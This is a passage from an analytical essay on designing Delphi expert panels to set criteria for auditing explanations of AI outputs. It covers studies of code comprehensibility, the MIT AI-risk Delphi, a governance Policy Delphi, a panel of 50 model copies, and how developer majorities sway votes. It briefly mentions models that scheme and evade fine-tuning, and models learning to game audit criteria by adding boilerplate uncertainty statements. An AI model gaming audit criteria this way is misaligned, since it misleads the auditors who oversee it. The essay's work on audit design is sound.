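A tau of 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 pairs were in the same order. A match this close would be unlikely by chance, even with 14 measures tested (p = 0.002 for a single measure). The order among the better measures is much less certain, since only three pairs separate the first row from the fourth. Arvan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used each engineer's ranking separately, but this check relies on the same eight methods.

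Students could answer the syntax questions, such as whether a name appears in a conditional expression, by searching the text without understanding what the code does. An audit checklist that only covers whether an explanation mentions uncertainty or names a cause could fail in the same way. It would be safer to have readers use the explanation, for instance to work out what the model would do if one input changed, and to record how long they take and how often they are right.

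### Nine legal experts and a rejected loan

State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts actual explanations of credit decisions. The experts filled in one questionnaire and the researchers held follow-up interviews, but nobody rated the explanations again after seeing the group's answers, so the study was not a Delphi. Of around 30 experts contacted, nine returned usable questionnaires, and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

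In the questionnaire, the experts took the role of a legal adviser at a bank whose AI system had turned down a customer's loan application. Each judged three of four types of explanation, for one correct rejection and one mistaken one. Whether the rejection was correct made little difference to their answers.

| Type of explanation | What it shows | Experts who judged it | Main reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
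| Global SHAP | How much each input matters to the system overall | 9 | Little help, because it leaves out this customer's case |
| Local SHAP | How much each input contributed to this decision | 8 | One expert found that it made the model understandable, two found it possibly misleading |
| DiCE | Similar applicants whom the system would have accepted | 6 | Informative, but disputed as a basis for challenging the decision |
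| LORE | A rule behind the rejection and a rule for getting accepted | 4 | From "hardly helpful" to "fairly intelligible" |

The experts had particular trouble with the plots, and several wanted plain text beside or instead of them. One interviewee found the explanations hard despite having "read a paper or two". The experts also found that the explanations lacked information about the training data and the score at which a customer counts as high-risk. Two interviewees especially wanted a justification that covered why the decision was lawful as well as how the system had reached it.

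Some of the experts' disagreements came from interpreting the word "understandable" differently. One interviewee had two standards in mind, the average person and the average lawyer, and another doubted that there is an average user. The experts also differed over what an explanation is. One liked that DiCE shows customers how to improve their chances, while another felt that changes a customer can't make don't explain anything. All nine could have voted for "the explanation must be understandable" without discovering these differences.

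European law also states a principle without settling how it applies to particular cases. The EU's data protection regulation, adopted in 2016, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. An Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract worth €10 a month went to court over what this requires. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Providing the algorithm is not enough, but telling the customer how different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. This gives some support to explanations like DiCE's, on which the experts had split.

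The study can't show how common each view is, because its panel had only nine people, mostly academics from the researchers' own networks. State and colleagues also acknowledge that some of their questions were leading. The biggest limitation for an audit is that they told the experts to assume the bank's explanations were truthful, an assumption an audit panel can't make. They feared that a bank acting in bad faith would distract the experts from the explanations themselves.

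### Is an agreed ranking still only opinion?

When five engineers agree that a piece of code is hard to follow, they are still giving their opinion. This is less of a problem for comprehensibility, because it depends partly on the reader and the panellists are readers. The student results also provide an independent check on the ranking. Students who took no part in the Delphi needed longer to work out the methods that the engineers had ranked as harder, which would be unlikely if the ranking reflected only group pressure.

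But opinions about comprehensibility can change while comprehension stays the same. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) gave software engineering students three Java methods with an invented difficulty score beside each. Students were randomly assigned to see a score of either 4 or 8, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). The 43 students in the analysis then answered questions about the code and rated its difficulty. Those who saw a 4 rated it 5.1 on average, and those who saw an 8 rated it 6.9. The two groups did equally well on a combined measure of speed and correctness, although a study of this size could have missed a moderate difference.

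A group median shown beside an example could have the same effect as the invented score. If ratings of an explanation's clarity rise after feedback, the organiser should check whether readers can now do more with the explanation. The panel also has to resemble the people who will use the explanation, since engineers may find something clear that an auditor can't follow.

Whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the model actually works, and readers are poor at noticing when it isn't. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants saw explanations of an AI's decisions that varied in correctness, then tried to predict its decisions. When the explanations were fully correct, 59% felt they understood how the AI works, and 37% still did when the explanations were only 55% correct. Across all conditions, participants' ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding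 correlated only weakly with how well they predicted the AI (0.24 at most).

Concrete examples let an organiser measure this weakness in a panel. The organiser can mix true and false explanations, without telling the panellists which are which, and count how many false ones each panellist accepts. If the panel rates true and false explanations about equally, its votes may still be useful on clarity, but its criterion for faithfulness should require a test on the model instead of a reader's judgement. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes testing whether seeing the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. This test needs some care, because an explanation could fail it by being false or just by being unreadable.

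Preparing such specimens takes a lot of work. The invented case of the deleted file needed 300 runs of the model to expose one false explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary between tasks and models, so the organiser should use only cases where the cause is beyond reasonable dispute. Panellists also need more time to judge each specimen. The obesity surgery panel rated 97 items in a round, while the engineers judged only eight short methods. A record of what an AI agent did can be far longer than 20 lines. An audit panel may manage only a dozen specimens, so it would make sense for most of them to be borderline explanations or false ones that sound convincing.

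## Delphi studies of AI risk and governance

Three recent studies used the Delphi method, or something close to it, on questions about advanced AI, which are harder for a panel to judge than a short Java method or a loan decision. One team wanted to rank risks, another to map disagreements about policy, and the third to produce probabilities that other people could reproduce. None of them asked what makes an explanation adequate, but an audit panel could adopt any of these aims, and each would lead to a different questionnaire.

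### 272 experts and 24 risks

The largest of the three is MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026. The researchers surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 risks could do by 2030. They also rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and how responsible each actor is for dealing with it. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about.

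The results are meant to help people decide what to work on first. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan that leaders in information, national security and finance, the three most exposed sectors, should understand that their exposure is not generic.

One of the 24 risks is a lack of transparency or interpretability, which includes difficulty explaining how AI systems reach decisions. More experts claimed to know about this risk than about any other (163 of the 272), so an audit panel of 60 to 80 people, the size supported by Manyara and colleagues' simulations, looks feasible. However, these experts assessed their own expertise, and someone can know a lot about the risk without being able to judge an explanation of a particular output.

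In the MIT study, a vulnerability or responsibility item reached consensus if at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% were exactly on it. Most of the medical Delphis count only high ratings toward consensus, but under the MIT rule a panel can also reach consensus that an actor is hardly responsible at all.

The study describes its rule for agreement inconsistently. The threshold is more than 60% of ratings on the median in the methods section and more than 50% in the notes on the study's design, while the chart captions mention only the 90% condition. The difference could change which items count as agreed.

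Experts reached consensus on most ratings of the two most vulnerable groups, AI users and people affected by AI decisions. For most risks, they also reached consensus on how responsible companies that develop general-purpose AI are. Consensus was much rarer in the middle of the scale. Among the vulnerability ratings of actors, 81% of the items with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") reached consensus, compared with 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable".

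The rule probably accounts for some of this gap. If the median is 5, at least half of the experts must have answered 5, so the item is already close to meeting the 60% condition. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that much agreement, because 20% of experts could have answered 3 while 40% answered lower and 40% higher. An audit panel that used this rule might conclude that it agreed about essential criteria and disagreed about moderately useful ones, even though part of the difference came from the scale.

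To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The researchers judged that the usual consensus thresholds don't suit such answers, so they set none and reported averages instead. Asking for a single level would have made a threshold easy to apply but hidden how unsure each expert was. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes.

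Averages can hide disagreement. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and a tenth puts it at 65%, the mean is 11%, although only one thinks the chance is above 10%. The MIT researchers acknowledge that experts differed most sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the averages don't represent a shared view.

The experts were also divided when they had to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice. If everyone had chosen three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk. A panel that rates many explanation criteria as essential could be just as divided about which three an auditor should check first.

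### Pre-filled answers

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds, a far larger share than in the health-AI Delphi. Before rounds 2 and 3, the experts saw histograms of the ratings along with each other's written reasons. At least some of this feedback also included an AI-generated summary of the reasons.

The researchers filled in the forms for the later rounds with each expert's earlier answers to save the experts time. The average expert claimed to know about just over eight of the risks, and each risk required up to 28 ratings of actors and sectors, so an expert could have to give more than 200 ratings per round, plus the estimates of severity.

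However, pre-filling makes an unchanged answer the default. An expert who reads the feedback, thinks again and stands by a rating leaves the same record as one who scrolls past the question. Suppose 40 of 100 panellists scroll past and the other 60 repeat their ratings 75% of the time, as Lange and colleagues' patients did on a five-point scale without any feedback. The 60 would repeat 45 ratings, so 85 of the 100 ratings would stay the same, compared with 75 if everyone had answered afresh. The panel would look steadier only because 40 people had skipped the question.

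Because answers were pre-filled, an unchanged rating doesn't show whether the expert reconsidered it. A changed answer is better evidence of reconsideration, since the expert had to act to change it. The written comments also show that some experts engaged with the feedback. One was surprised that so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts, and another argued against colleagues who had attributed bias to developers' choices of training data.

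The researchers considered a consensus criterion based on stability, but thought readers would find it harder to interpret than the one they used. Their consensus figures therefore don't show how many experts changed their ratings between September and November. Anyone with each expert's ratings from all three rounds could count the changes, but would have to allow for the default.

An audit panel could avoid most of this problem by printing each panellist's old rating beside an empty field. This would keep the main benefit of a reminder, since Meijering and Tobi found that experts who could not see their earlier ratings seemed to move further towards the group. If the questionnaire is too long for this, the organiser could leave a random tenth of the fields empty and compare how often answers changed in those fields and in the rest. A large difference would show that much of the apparent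 stability came from the form.

The written reasons also showed that experts had understood some questions differently. When asked who is responsible for risks to "AI welfare", some experts were thinking of harm to AI systems and others of harm to humans. Without the comments, their ratings might have looked like ordinary disagreement. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts of vulnerability and responsibility.

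### Who the experts worked for

The MIT study provides limited information about commercial interests. Its breakdown by employer covers 227 experts, of whom 9 (4%) worked for frontier AI companies and 30 (13%) for other companies. Another 156 worked at universities or other research organisations. An employer is only a rough guide to commercial interests, since a professor may also advise an AI company or own shares in one. The study's limitations section mentions that volunteers for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI, and that most of the panel was male and from Europe or North America, but it doesn't discuss financial interests.

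The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design. According to MIT, the bank did not influence the collection, analysis, interpretation or reporting of the data. Two of the study's authors work for the bank, and many of the authors also took part as experts. Nothing in the study suggests that the funding affected the panel's conclusion that developers and governments bear most of the responsibility, though a bank that uses AI might like that conclusion.

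On a risk that 163 people rated, all nine employees of frontier companies could have rejected the majority's view without preventing consensus. The overall figures therefore can't show whether the developers accepted the responsibility that the panel assigned to them. Publishing the ratings by type of employer would help, although nine people are too few for a precise comparison. (The effect of a panel made up mostly of developers is a separate question, and the next section takes it up.)

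### A panel that didn't have to agree

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) report a two-round Policy Delphi on the future of AI governance in Europe, run between April and June 2024. A Policy Delphi sets out competing positions instead of seeking agreement, so its organisers can treat a persistent split as a useful result, whereas in a conventional Delphi it usually means that an item has failed.

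The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one round.

| Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Answered both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Academics | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| NGOs and think tanks | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Industry | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 19 | 12 |

Round 2 was closer to a second survey than to a repeat of the first. Ojanen and colleagues wrote new questions about specific policies, mentioned the earlier findings only in general terms, and did not ask anyone to revise an answer. They argue that people who joined in round 2 could not meaningfully revise round 1 answers, and that these newcomers added points of view. This is reasonable for a study of disagreement, but the study cannot show whether participants would still have disagreed after exchanging arguments.

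In the round 1 questionnaire, experts rated several statements twice, once for how desirable the outcome was and once for how likely. For example, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade was desirable, but only about a quarter thought it was likely. This format would suit an audit panel well because the panel could say that a criterion is essential and that developers can't yet meet it, which the health-AI panel had no way of doing.

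Ojanen and colleagues also labelled consensus as high if more than 80% of answers fell on two neighbouring points of the five-point scale, medium if more than 70% did, and low if more than 60% did. The pair could include the neutral midpoint, which makes some of the labels misleading. On whether safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on larger AI models, 41% of experts answered "unlikely" and 41% "neutral". The paper reports this as high consensus, although only half of that group had made a prediction.

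The experts still disagreed on several questions in round 2. Only 58% agreed that the EU should regulate the chips and computing power behind AI, and 21% disagreed, which was below the lowest level of consensus. They also disagreed about the value of international treaties. Their ratings varied most on a proposed scientific body for AI governance, modelled on the UN's climate panel or the physics laboratory CERN.

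Some disagreements appeared only in the comments. The experts gave similar ratings of how risky AI development would be for society, but some were thinking about near-term harms and others about long-term threats to human survival. These groups would probably want different policies.

Ojanen and colleagues found more agreement, or at least more neutrality, than they had expected, and they acknowledge that the make-up of the panel may be part of the reason. In round 2, 80% of experts disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, and only one member of that panel worked in industry. The percentages match 16 out of 20 answers, apparently including one from a person who did not finish the questionnaire. The paper calls this consensus high, but under the published rule exactly 80% is medium.

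### A ranking that hid a split

The most relevant result for a panel on explanations comes from round 1, in which 21 experts ranked five priorities for AI governance from 1 (most important) to 5.

| Priority | Sum of ranks | Mean rank | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, fairness and trustworthiness | 59 | 2.81 | 4 |
| Access to computing power and data | 63 | 3.00 | 2 |
| Safety of advanced models | 63 | 3.00 | 0 |
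| Concentration of power | 64 | 3.05 | 2 |
| Citizen participation | 66 | 3.14 | 3 |

Ojanen and colleagues present transparency as the top priority among several that the experts agreed on, but the experts as a group had no order of priorities. The rank sums are almost equal, which implies a Kendall's W of only about 0.006 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement).

The experts were also sharply divided about transparency, the top-ranked option. Its rankings had an interquartile range of 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is only possible if roughly a quarter or more of the panel ranked it first and roughly a quarter or more ranked it last. A Policy Delphi is designed to find such splits, and the researchers could have used a second round to ask both groups to explain their rankings. Instead, they dropped ranking questions because experts had found them difficult and considered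 several of the options equally important.

Ranking can still be useful. In Arvan and colleagues' study, engineers ranked eight pieces of code with a high level of agreement, but they were comparing concrete examples of the same kind. It is harder to say whether transparency matters more than limits on corporate power, partly because each covers so much. A panel on explanations would probably do better to rank sample explanations than broad principles.

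### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, replaced the entire human panel. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To determine how much confidence to place in such an argument, the researchers needed probabilities for its lowest-level claims. They were concerned, as an external auditor would be, that outsiders can't reproduce a probability that a developer's staff reached by subjective judgement.

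Their panel consisted of 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the frontier. The researchers wrote 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or an analyst of regulatory policy, and assigned them in turn, so ten roles appeared twice. The procedure then followed these steps:

1. Each instance received a description of a possible event and gave a probability that it would happen.
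2. The program calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 50 answers. If the standard deviation was below 10 percentage points, the exercise ended.
3. Otherwise, every instance received a summary that included the other answers, and gave a new probability. There could be up to five rounds.
4. The program combined the answers into a weighted average, in which instances that had changed their answers less between rounds counted for more.

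The researchers also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a high value in order to get varied answers.

The weighting is questionable. Suppose one instance answers 60%, 61% and 60% in three rounds, while another starts at 90%, drops to 60% after the first feedback and ends at 40%. The first would receive more than 40 times the weight of the second. If the feedback contained a good argument, the weighting penalises the instance that changed its answer in response. Consistent answers make the result easier to reproduce, but they can still be wrong.

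Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The questions appeared there after the model's training data ended, and their answers were known by the time of the test. The model panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the human forecasters', meaning that events it rated at, say, 70% happened closer to 70% of the time. The panel was better calibrated even though the humans' last forecasts could draw on more than six months of additional news.

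This is an encouraging result for a small model, but a forecaster can be well calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the humans', which may explain part of its score. Agreement within the panel was a weak guide to accuracy. Forecasts tended to be wrong more often when the instances disagreed more, but the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

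The researchers then applied the procedure to eight possible objections to a safety case about cyberattacks. The panel gave seven of them a probability between 62% and 73%. These included the objections that developers have an incentive not to shut down a system (67%) and that evaluators may bias their tests under pressure (66%). The panel gave the eighth objection, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, a probability of 19%. The researchers ran the procedure ten times, and the standard deviation between runs was only 4 to 7 percentage points.

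They see this consistency as a benefit of the method, and it is one for reproducibility. But nobody knows the right answers to these eight questions, so the reruns can't show that the estimates are accurate, since the same error could recur in every run.

Even the small differences between runs may be too large for a safety case. Barrett and colleagues calculated that to be 95% confident in a seven-part fragment of an argument, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each part. The variation between runs is several times larger than the 0.7 percentage points of doubt this allows for each part.

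### Why fifty answers can count as two

Agreement among panellists is useful evidence only when their errors are at least partly independent. Copies of one model share the same training data and weights, so if the data contain a misconception, all 50 copies are likely to repeat it.

The role descriptions do little to change this. An instance in the role of an economist may use economists' vocabulary and consider different factors, but it has no data or professional experience that the other 49 lack. The high temperature adds random variation around the model's usual answers, which can look like a range of opinions. Averaging removes that variation but not the shared error.

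A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally variable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as precise as the average of this many independent estimates:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number for 50 estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

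If the correlation were 0.5, adding copies could never raise the effective number above 2. The true correlation between copies of GPT-4o-mini could be higher or lower, and someone could estimate it from the 100 Metaculus questions. A more capable model would probably make fewer errors, but its copies would still share them.

The same formula applies to people who read the same papers or work for the same company, so a human panel of 50 may be worth far fewer than 50 independent opinions. But an organiser can recruit people with different training and employers, who have seen different evidence. Using several different models would help similarly, though many learn from overlapping data. The five models that judged conversations in He and colleagues' study often disagreed about the same rule, so different models are at least not interchangeable.

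The feedback between rounds creates another problem. Each instance received the other instances' answers in its next prompt, and a language model's output depends heavily on its prompt. If the answers then converge, the model may just be repeating numbers from the feedback. Human panellists also conform, but they can draw on knowledge that is not in the feedback.

These weaknesses matter most when nobody can check the result. Khan and Prithula (2025), in *PSI-Delphi*, propose a panel of synthetic experts for such cases, in which people must decide how to weight different factors and there is no objective answer. Their method is meant to be transparent and reproducible. But without a right answer to compare with, a misconception shared by all the synthetic experts would look the same as a well-founded consensus.

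Explanations of AI outputs add a further risk, because the audited model and the panel's model may have the same developer or similar training. The panel could then rate an explanation highly because it resembles text that the panel's own model would have produced, whether or not the explanation is faithful.

An organiser could still use a model panel to prepare for a human one. It takes little effort to run a draft questionnaire through several models, change one word and see whether the answers shift. If "would have changed the action" and "might have changed the action" receive the same ratings, the organiser should make the difference clearer before asking any experts. Barrett and colleagues expect a mixed panel of humans and models to work better than models alone. In a mixed panel, the models' answers should probably not count towards the consensus threshold, since an organiser could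 otherwise reach 80% by adding copies of a model.

### Which aim suits explanation criteria

Estimating probabilities is the Delphi task least suited to setting criteria for explanations. If an auditor can test whether an explanation is faithful, a panel's estimate, whether from people or models, would be a poor substitute for the test. An estimate might be useful when the auditor can't get the access needed for testing, but the auditor should then report the lack of access along with the estimate.

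Ranking is more useful because auditors have limited time and need to know what to check first. But a ranking does not set a pass mark, and it depends on the panellists understanding the items in the same way. Panellists in the MIT study understood "AI welfare" differently, and the same may happen with "transparency" or "faithfulness".

The best starting point is therefore the Policy Delphi, provided it includes the feedback that Ojanen and colleagues left out. Experts have not yet settled what an audit explanation is for or how much access auditors should have, and an early vote could hide these disagreements behind vague wording. It would help to sort them as the MIT researchers do, by whether better evidence could settle them. The researchers regard disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk as mostly factual, and disagreement about who is responsible as mostly a matter of values.

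If panellists disagree about whether 100 reruns are enough to show what caused an output, much of the disagreement is factual. The organiser can test this on cases where the cause is known and report how often 100 reruns give the wrong answer. The panel can then vote on what error rate to accept, and a conventional consensus threshold makes sense for that vote. If panellists disagree about whether a developer should fail an audit for refusing access to a model's internals, further rounds may only pressure the minority into giving in. The organiser should report both positions, with the reasons for each and the number of people who hold it, to whoever has the authority to set the audit's rules.

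## What happens when most panellists build the systems being judged

Of the MIT panellists whose employers are known, only 4% worked for frontier AI companies. A panel on explanations of frontier models could easily have a majority from these companies, because many of the people who have studied such a model from the inside work for the company that built it. Those panellists would be helping to write a test that their own employers have to pass.

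### Managers and family physicians

Medical researchers have studied a similar conflict. *The Effect of Panel Membership and Feedback on Ratings* (Campbell, Hann and colleagues, 1999) describes a two-round Delphi in which health-care managers and family physicians rated 240 possible indicators of primary care quality in the UK. After the first round, the researchers randomly assigned panellists to see either only their own profession's ratings or the whole panel's.

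The managers rated the indicators higher than the physicians did. In round 2, panellists who had seen the whole panel's ratings moved towards the other profession. The researchers could randomly assign feedback but not profession, so this is good evidence about the effect of feedback but weaker evidence about why the professions differed.

The indicators would have measured the family physicians' own work. The physicians may have rated them lower to protect themselves, or because they knew which ones were unfair. For example, a physician whose patients often miss appointments has good reason to object to an indicator that counts completed check-ups.

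Campbell and colleagues also cite earlier observational studies in which physicians who used a procedure rated it more highly than those who did not. The two findings are consistent if people tend to rate their own methods generously and to be strict about the standards others apply to them. But surgeons who perform an operation presumably do so because they believe in it, and they have seen more of its results, so their higher ratings could reflect knowledge as well as self-interest.

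A developer on an audit panel would rate both their own product and the standards used to judge it. The question of whether a model's written reasoning can serve as an explanation is about the product, while the question of whether an auditor must be able to rerun the model 100 times is about a standard. If developers behaved like the physicians, they would be generous about the written reasoning and reluctant to accept the rerun requirement, and both tendencies would make the audit easier to pass.

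In a small panel, one seat can decide the outcome. Suppose that everyone who uses a procedure rates it 8 out of 9 and everyone else rates it 5. A panel of five users and four non-users has a median of 8, while a panel of four users and five non-users has a median of 5. Under the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, the first median is in the "appropriate" range and the second is in the "uncertain" range, even though each group's ratings are the same in both panels.

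*SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the usual RAND panel as five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. *The impact of patient preferences and costs* describes two panels on spinal manipulation whose organisers deliberately mixed experts who used the treatment with experts who did not. An audit panel could similarly mix people who build frontier models with people who don't.

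### What four developers wanted from an explanation

Developers might vote differently from other people for reasons other than commercial interest. In *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023) followed a team at a Zurich hospital for about a year as it designed an AI tool for intensive care. The tool predicts whether a patient who has had a certain kind of brain haemorrhage will later lose blood flow to part of the brain.

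The study counts 112 clinicians and developers, but only four were developers: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers. Its account of what developers want therefore describes one small team. The total may also count some people twice, because it equals the sum of 95 survey responses, six focus group participants and 11 interviews.

These developers wanted clinicians to understand what the model was doing, so they added charts of Shapley values, which estimate how much each input raised or lowered the risk score. The clinicians found much of this unhelpful. One senior physician objected, "I am not a mathematician", and wanted to know whether the score made sense clinically. If the risk had been high on a certain day, the physician wanted to know what the team had done that day and whether the patient went on to develop the condition. Bienefeld and colleagues concluded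 that clinicians could trust a result without understanding how the model had reached it, if the result fitted established medical knowledge.

On this point an auditor needs something closer to what the developers wanted. The false explanation that the deleted file was a duplicate is plausible in much the same way as a clinically sensible risk score. Another physician in the Zurich study became suspicious when the tool gave weight to a high white blood cell count, because the physician knew of no link between the count and the condition. This is a sensible reason to doubt the prediction, but the chart may have described the model correctly. An auditor would want to know that the model was relying on the white blood cell count, especially if it shouldn't have been.

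Replacing developers with experts in the subject could therefore make a panel worse at defining a faithful explanation. But the Zurich developers were building a tool with its users, not defending a finished product to an auditor. Their model was also small, trained on data from 143 patients. The study is better evidence of how professional habits differ than of how developers would vote when their employer has something to lose. The larger health-AI Delphi can't show this either, because it had too few panellists to compare developers with clinicians.

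### Counting the votes

Suppose a panel has 21 developers and nine others, such as auditors, academics and regulators. If a criterion needs 70% of the votes, or 21, the developers can pass it even if all nine others object. If it needs 80%, or 24, the developers must win over three of the others.

The higher threshold makes criteria easier to block. Ten of the 30 panellists have to withhold support to block a criterion under the 70% rule, but only seven under the 80% rule, so a third of the 21 developers could do it alone. If 14 developers and all nine others support a criterion, it gets 23 votes, or 77%, and fails the 80% rule. If each group counts equally, the result is the average of 67% and 100%, or 83%, and the criterion passes.

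Being able to block an audit criterion usually matters more than being able to pass one, because most criteria require something of the developer. If the panel rejects such a criterion, the auditor has one fewer thing to check. Being able to pass a criterion matters when it is permissive, such as "The model's own written reasoning is sufficient for low-risk outputs."

The table compares several rules for this panel. It assumes that everyone votes and that, when one group tries to block a criterion, everyone in the other group supports it.

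| Rule | Others needed if all 21 developers say yes | Developers needed to block | Others needed to block | 14 developers and 9 others in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the whole panel | 0 | 10 | Cannot block | Passes |
| 80% of the whole panel | 3 | 7 | 7 | Fails |
| 80%, with both groups weighted equally | 6 | 9 | 4 | Passes |
| 80% of each group | 8 | 5 | 2 | Fails |
| 80% of the others and more than half of the developers | 8 | 11 | 2 | Passes |
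| 80% of the others, with developers not voting | 8 | Cannot block | 2 | Passes |

Requiring 80% of each group to approve a criterion stops developers from passing a weak one over the other panellists' objections. But it also lets five developers block a strict one, whereas under the ordinary 80% rule it would take seven. The fifth rule avoids this by requiring strong support from the other panellists but only a majority of the developers. However, two of the nine other panellists can then block any criterion, so the rule would work better with more non-developers on the panel.

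Dropout can change these numbers during the study. Under the ordinary 80% rule, if three of the nine others leave, a criterion needs 22 of the remaining 27 votes, and the developers need only one outside supporter. If a fourth leaves, the 21 developers make up 81% of the panel and can pass any criterion on their own. Auditors and regulators may well be busier than the staff a large company has assigned to the task, so the organiser should report attrition for each group separately.

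Since the same 23 supporters can produce either result, the organiser also has to choose the rule before seeing any votes.

### Anonymity hides rank but not interest

Anonymity protects panellists from pressure by senior colleagues, but it does little to counter an interest that many of them share. If 21 people each prefer a test that their employer can pass, they can vote the same way without meeting or knowing one another's names.

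Anonymity can also make a shared interest harder to notice. A panellist would probably treat the comment "No developer could do this at a reasonable cost" differently depending on whether it came from an independent researcher or from someone whose team would have to do the work. Labelling each comment with the writer's type of employer would help without revealing names.

Anonymity does weaken the employer's influence in one respect, because a developer's employee who privately thinks a strict criterion is right can vote for it if the company will never find out. The organiser therefore has to keep individual ratings from the companies, and should not publish results for a group so small that colleagues could guess who voted how.

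Feedback can increase a majority's influence further, because the panel's average lies closer to the larger group's average and the smaller group has further to move towards it. Suppose the 21 developers give a criterion an average rating of 5 and the nine others give it an 8. The panel's average is 5.9. If everyone then moves halfway towards it, the developers rise to about 5.5 and the others fall to about 7. The others have moved more than twice as far as the developers, without being given any reason to change their ratings.

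Campbell and colleagues' trial makes some movement of this kind likely, although it doesn't show how large it would be with AI developers. A median would be even more one-sided. If every developer answered 5 and every other panellist answered 8, the median would be 5, and the summary would hide the nine who disagreed. Reporting each group's results separately would prevent this.

The developer majority may also contribute less independent evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the errors of any two developers have a correlation of 0.5, because they share training and interests, and the errors of any two other panellists have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for the effective number of estimates, the 21 developers then provide as much evidence as about two independent panellists, and the nine others as much as five. These correlations are invented, and a developer may know far more than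 any of the other panellists, so the calculation doesn't justify ignoring developers' views.

### The case for developers

Developers know what is feasible. A panel without them might demand a complete account of every internal step behind an output, and then every explanation would fail and the criterion would be useless. Developers also know what tests require. Regenerating a short answer 100 times takes little computing power, but rerunning a task that took an AI agent a day could take a great deal, and the agent's original environment may no longer exist.

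Panellists who build the systems also have the deepest access to them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks frontier companies to give outside evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. This request implies that those employees can currently see things that outsiders can't. Someone who has watched hundreds of explanations fail inside a company could warn a panel about problems that an outsider would discover only after the criterion was in use.

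People who train models should also be good at spotting criteria that a company could game. For example, they know that if a criterion rewards explanations that mention uncertainty, a model can easily learn to add a sentence about uncertainty to every explanation. And companies are probably more willing to follow rules they helped to write, which matters while the audits are voluntary.

Developers don't always agree with their employers. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the former Google DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai expressed similar fears, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Staff with such views might want stricter criteria than many academics do. But both men had left their companies, and if the most worried people tend to leave,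 those who remain to represent the companies will be less worried on average.

Panellists who don't build the systems also have interests. Auditors sell audits, and a criterion that requires more tests gives them more work. Several signatories of the open letter lead organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit from the access they demand. Academics may want companies to open their models for research. A panel run entirely by such people could ask for more than an audit needs.

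These are strong arguments for having developers on the panel, but most of them don't support giving developers a majority. One well-informed engineer can explain why a test would take a month, and 20 more who agree won't improve the explanation. If the engineer is wrong, a rival company's engineer is probably the best person to say so, which is a reason to invite developers from several companies. Only the argument about companies' willingness to follow the rules depends on votes, and even then a company may care more about being able to object publicly than about how many of its staff voted.

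### Limiting the majority's power

The simplest remedy is to recruit fewer developers. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* describes a panel of 14 that judged guidelines on informed consent in clinical studies. The panel included five patient representatives, three investigators, three ethics experts, two people from the pharmaceutical industry and one regulator. For a panel of that size, members counted as agreeing if no more than four ratings fell outside the third of the scale that contained the median, so the two industry representatives could argue their case but not block agreement by themselves.

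If that isn't possible, the organiser can set a separate threshold for each group. Publishing each group's ratings is useful under any rule. A result of "62% of developers and 100% of others" gives a regulator much more information than a single figure of 73%, which could also mean that most developers were in favour and most of the others were against. The open letter similarly asks companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of company employees.

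Separating panellists into groups requires a rule for who belongs in each. A panellist's employer is often not enough to decide this, because a professor may consult for a developer and an auditor may earn most of their income from one. On the panel of 30, three such people among the nine panellists who aren't developers would be enough to give the developers the outside votes they need to meet the 80% rule.

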